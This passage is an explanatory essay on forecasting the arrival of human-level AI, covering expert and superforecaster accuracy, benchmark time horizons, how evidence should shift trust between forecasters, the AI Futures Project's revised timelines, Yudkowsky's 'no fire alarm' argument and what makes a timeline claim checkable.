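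Narrow expertise is a more serious problem. Researchers can know how a model works without knowing how quickly investment will grow or whether a trend in technology will continue. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has partly attributed his fears about AI to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini argue that predictions about AGI rest largely on beliefs about history and technological change, and that people who study those subjects should have more say. But including more kinds of experts may change the forecasts less than hoped, because those of LEAP's computer scientists, economists and policy researchers hardly differ.

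Superforecasters earned their record mostly on geopolitics. They matched the experts on the prize problem and did slightly better on time horizons, but they did not predict the jump in mathematics. Few members of the public follow AI research, and their estimates were less accurate than the experts' on FrontierMath and time horizons but more accurate on the prize problem. None of these groups has been reliable enough to justify ignoring the others.

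### From test scores to human-level AI

Experts' advice is most useful on the kinds of questions where their mistakes would already have shown up. People who follow benchmark trends closely have earned some trust on next year's scores, whatever they think about AGI. Someone who understands city regulations may be a better guide to the spread of self-driving taxis. Mayland expected these taxis to make 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, against the expert median of 7.3%, because he thought permits and manufacturing would hold them back, and his forecast will be easy to score. Nobody has comparable practice at forecasting human-level AI, which requires judging abilities that current tests cover badly or not at all.

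The 2025 survey shows that a good record of predicting benchmark scores is only weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2035. If the actual 2025 scores had a 30% chance under the early view and a 25% chance under the late view, seeing them should raise the probability of an early arrival from 50% to about 55%. The 30% and 25% are invented, but the participants' nearly equal accuracy suggests that the true figures were also close together.

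Data from inside the AI companies are more direct evidence of what the scores mean for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, if the benchmarks implied ten hours, its staff could rely on AI for tasks of about 18 minutes. METR gives reasons to expect such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals.

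A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 129 days, they would reach today's inferred benchmark level in less than two years. A delay that short would hardly change a forecast of human-level AI in the 2030s. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to establish a trend. If the difference in growth persists, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong by decades about when AI can do people's jobs.

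Even on METR's tasks, a steady doubling of the time horizon can hide changes in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models have since made the harder increase too, so the finding is no reason to think that progress has stalled. But it means a forecaster could have extended the early trend correctly without knowing why it would hold.

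The experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is still a reason to move their median estimate for AGI somewhat earlier than 2050, especially since they gave it before Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. How much earlier depends on whether AI's judgement improves as fast as its test scores. METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) later found its successor, Mythos 5.2, much better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Correct forecasts of its test scores would not have been enough to predict that conclusion.

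## Why a confident date is hard to check

One person says that human-level AI will arrive within five years, and another says it won't arrive this century. Waiting to see who is right will tell us less than one would expect, even if both people are honest and know the field well.

### An event that happens once

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. If she gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, for example, it should rain on about 70 of them. Nobody can run the same check on forecasts of human-level AI, because it will arrive once or not at all. If someone gives it a 10% chance by 2030 and it arrives in 2029, the estimate may have been foolish, or it may have been reasonable and an unlikely event happened.

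Forecasters have no record of predicting AGI's arrival, so people usually judge them by their record on other questions. But AI researchers have expertise in the technology and superforecasters have expertise in forecasting, and Sarma and colleagues find no evidence of which matters more for predicting AGI. Getting that evidence would require comparing the two groups' predictions across several arrivals of AGI.

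The forecast "not this century" is especially hard to test. It could turn out wrong on any day, but nobody can confirm it until the century ends. For the next thirty years, its prediction is also the same as that of a much weaker claim, "not in the next thirty years".

Forecasts can also influence the event they predict. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Chipmakers then planned around that rate, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts may work in a similar way, since early dates attract money and talent. If AGI does arrive early, it will be hard to separate the forecasters' foresight from their influence on the outcome.

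### What a year without arrival shows

Suppose Anna gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within four years, and Ben gives 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each thinks the chance is the same every year until it arrives. Anna's probability of four years in a row without arrival is 50%, so her probability for one such year is 0.5^(1/4), or 84.1%. Ben's is 0.9^(1/4), or 97.4%.

Suppose a year passes without human-level AI. Anna gave this a probability of 84.1% and Ben gave it 97.4%, so under Bayes' rule the odds that Anna is right rather than Ben are multiplied by 84.1/97.4, or about 0.86. A reader who trusted them equally should now favor Ben by 54 to 46. After four such years, the odds have been multiplied by 50/90, or about 0.56, and the reader should favor Ben by 64 to 36.

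Four years after Anna's forecast, a fair reader still gives it more than a third of the weight. The reader's own forecast for the next four years has fallen only from 30%, the average of 50% and 10%, to about 24%. Reaching odds of ten to one against Anna would take nearly 16 years. In the meantime, she can repeat her forecast every four years without contradicting herself, because a constant rate always gives a 50% chance over the next four years.

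Interim milestones can provide much earlier evidence of which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that any human-level AI could learn an office job over three months from a colleague's corrections. Anna gives a 70% chance that some AI will do this within a year, and Ben gives 20%.

| What happens | Odds on Anna change by a factor of | Trust in Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
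| One year without human-level AI | 0.86 | 46 and 54 |
| Four years without human-level AI | 0.56 | 36 and 64 |
| No AI reaches the milestone within a year | 0.38 | 27 and 73 |
| An AI reaches the milestone within a year, but human-level AI has not arrived | 3.1 | 76 and 24 |

A missed milestone is as informative as nearly seven years of waiting for the event itself. If an AI reaches it, Anna gains a lot of trust in a year when waiting alone would have cost her some. (Her 70% includes the 16% chance she gives to human-level AI arriving that year, so 54% remains for the last row. Ben's 20% leaves 17%, and 54/17 is about 3.1.)

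This works only when people disagree about the milestone, and they mostly agreed about the benchmark scores for 2025. The test must also measure what it appears to measure. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from a well-known knowledge test 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

One proposal is to hold regular forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier experiment of this kind from 2021 to 2023, in which AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Short-term feedback seems to help some people forecast better, though it can't show whether they have also become better at predicting AGI.

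### A measured speed and an unmeasured distance

Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving, at least on particular tests, but not how much more improvement is needed to reach human-level intelligence. Brooks makes this point with his analogy of the unknown gravity well. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains. It could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20%.

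The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used METR's time horizons in its model to predict when AI would fully automate coding. The group counts coding as fully automated when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group says it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

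The group now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that AI was doubling their speed, that the gain over working without AI was itself doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponds to working 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months.

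Moving the finish line in this calculation from 20 times to 32 times (the figure from the group's full model) adds less than four months. The starting point matters more, and it is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, which would leave 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on a METR study, is a speed-up of 4%, which would leave 44 months. Fully automated coding would also fall short of human-level AI, and nobody has measured the remaining distance.

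### Dates that move before they fall due

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have published unusually complete records of their forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The table gives the year by which each thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would have arrived. They now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older entries are rough conversions or refer to slightly different events.

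| Forecast held in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| Late 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

None of these dates has passed, and both men have already replaced most of them. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but this leaves outsiders with little to judge them by. If AGI arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo's admirers can cite the forecast he made in April 2025, and his critics can cite the one he made seven months later.

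Some revisions had little to do with events in the world. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier models with the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025, its predicted date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. A change of model can therefore move a date by about as much as the entire span of a forecast such as "within five years". Revisions can also change direction within months. In its mid-2026 update, the group judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. A few months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, it judged that the world was five months ahead of that scenario.

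The AI 2027 team was never sure of 2027, although newspapers implied that it had been when they reported its longer forecasts in January 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member when the scenario came out, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, although his median had already moved to 2028. Other members had later medians, and the writer suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is her most likely year, but she still thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI will arrive in another year or never.

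The ranges Kokotajlo and Lifland published in January 2026 are extremely wide. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. Lifland's years were 2028 and 2165. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reader asked how far Anthropic's coding agent was from a superhuman coder, and one of the authors replied, "I wish I had a more confident answer to give you!" Such wide ranges honestly reflect the forecasters' uncertainty, but almost nothing that happens in the next few decades could show them to be wrong.

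### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that there will be no unmistakable sign when human-level AI is close. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it gets people out of the building because everyone knows the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

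Yudkowsky expects many signs that human-level AI is getting closer but none that everyone accepts as a warning, because people will always be able to dispute what each advance means, as they did when Deep Blue won at chess.

He also thinks researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard the work feels with their current tools. A researcher who doesn't see how to build AGI will feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. The date also depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, and most researchers aren't among them.

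At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other predicted that AI would stay below 80% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a paper reported a score of about 70%, up from 50–60% and much closer to the predicted limit.

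Yudkowsky's argument has held up fairly well. He expected that, shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and when Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, people disagreed about whether it had. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed a series of remarkable thresholds, none of which dramatically changed policy. But we would see the same disagreement if AGI were forty years away, so the disagreement is not evidence that AGI is near.

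### Wright, Fermi and the problem of hindsight

Yudkowsky's historical evidence is that even inventors have failed to foresee their own success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, checked these stories and found them less clear than they sound.

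Wright is the only source for his remark. In a speech in Paris in 1908, after he had become famous, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". Aird suggests that he may have improved the story, misremembered it or been describing a moment of frustration rather than a considered forecast. Wright was still working on the problem that September, when he described his gliding experiments to engineers in Chicago in the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901).

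The version on TodayInSci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* continues, "Ever since, I have distrusted myself and avoided all predictions". That can't be literally true, because in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1 January 1908), Wright told his friend Chanute, an engineer, that he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently.

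Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that a ten per cent chance of dying is not remote. Yudkowsky's figure of 90% is therefore fair, but events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single case can't show that Fermi was badly calibrated. Yudkowsky also recalls that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, but he admits he didn't keep the source, so that claim is best left out.

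A commenter on Aird's post replied that the 10% hardly matters, because less than four years before the first reactor, the leading expert still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed. This is a good reply. It shows that experts can be unaware of how close a breakthrough is, but not how often that happens.

Yudkowsky and the others who tell these stories of failed forecasts chose them to make a point, so it matters how often experts' forecasts fail. Aird notes that someone who searches the history of technology for embarrassing forecasts could find four whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1%. Finding four is about equally likely in either case, so it barely helps us tell which is true.

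Examples of the opposite mistake, expecting success too soon, are just as easy to find. In the same letter of January 1908, Wright recalled that three aviators in France had predicted two years earlier that the French would surpass the Wrights within three months. The French had not done so by then. AI's founders made the same kind of mistake about their own field.

Wright's own prediction is harder to score. Twelve days after Wright wrote the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Whether the prediction was correct depends on when the five years began and what counts as a solution, and Wright specified neither in the letter.

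### Confidence on both sides

Yudkowsky concluded that people can rarely predict the timing of a breakthrough with confidence more than a year or two ahead. He directed this mainly at researchers who said AGI was decades away, since they would need to know which pieces were missing and how hard those pieces would be to find. Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive within five years needs the same knowledge, because a single unnoticed missing piece could take twenty years to find.

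The heads of AI laboratories are closest to the best knowledge in the field, which may let them predict progress a few months ahead. By Yudkowsky's account, Fermi was no longer in doubt three months before his reactor ran, because by then he could see how to build it. To be confident about the next five years, the heads of laboratories would have to see much further ahead than Fermi did.

The argument counts only against certainty, so it doesn't apply to someone who gives AGI a 40% chance, or a 15% chance, of arriving within five years. According to Slate Star Codex, several researchers in the first ESPAI survey were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100. They worked in the same field and had access to the same published results, so at least one group was far too sure.

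Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining forecasters' methods. They rate the robustness of several signals about AGI, and give specific dates a low rating because the forecasters have no track record and small changes in a model's assumptions greatly change its date. They give high ratings to investment, the growth of computing power and the general shift towards earlier forecasts. The rating for the shift seems generous because, although surveys, prediction markets and models have moved in the same direction, Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. The ratings also measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date.

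### What makes a claim checkable

A claim about AGI can be checked if it has a definition and resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened and who decides. It should give probabilities for several dates, so that others can score it without waiting for one deadline. It should also include interim predictions that people with opposing views would dispute. The forecaster should say what would change her mind and, when she does change it, explain why. A reader of the AI Futures Project's January post commented that the facts or framings behind a revision are more interesting than the new date.

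The group does well by these standards because it publishes full distributions and grades its own scenario, including what it got wrong. AI 2027 was right that coding would be the main story of early 2026, but wrong that China would have consolidated its AI projects by the middle of the year. Lifland is also candid about why he revised his median. He moved it earlier in 2022 because he had badly underestimated progress on two tests, and again in mid-2024, partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. However, since mid-2026 the group has based its dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies deliberately slow it down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

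Most public claims fall well short of this standard. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", as Sarma and colleagues report. The company deserves credit for giving a narrow window, which has now opened. It also made a stronger claim by writing "will" than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in 2024, when he said that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". His statement is almost impossible to refute because it claims only that something could happen.

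But the 2025 sentence gives no probability, and it is unclear what evidence would settle it. In January 2026 Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields within one to two years, which ends almost a year after the original window. Supporters can already cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and critics can cite METR's finding that models design useless tests. Anthropic could have made the claim checkable by naming three sciences and a panel of specialists in each, and giving a probability that by March 2027 every panel would credit an AI with a major discovery made without human guidance.

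Yann LeCun's claim that language models are incapable of human-level intelligence is hard to test because it has no date and its truth depends on which systems still count as language models. His forecast for human-level AI by other means is not much easier to test. In October 2024 he wrote that it "will take several years if not a decade", but added that it could take much longer, so its arrival at any time after the next few years would fit his forecast.

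He could still turn his argument about language models into a good test, because he says what they lack, above all a world model. He might, for example, give a 90% chance that by the end of 2029 no system trained only on text will be able to control a robot that tidies eight out of ten kitchens it has never seen. He could also say in advance whether a success would change his mind or lead him to look for something else the models lack.

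Yudkowsky's question to the panel is a quick way to ask anyone who is sure that AGI is far away for such a prediction. People who are sure that it is near could answer the reverse question by naming the least impressive thing that they are very confident AI will do within two years but that most sceptics think it won't.
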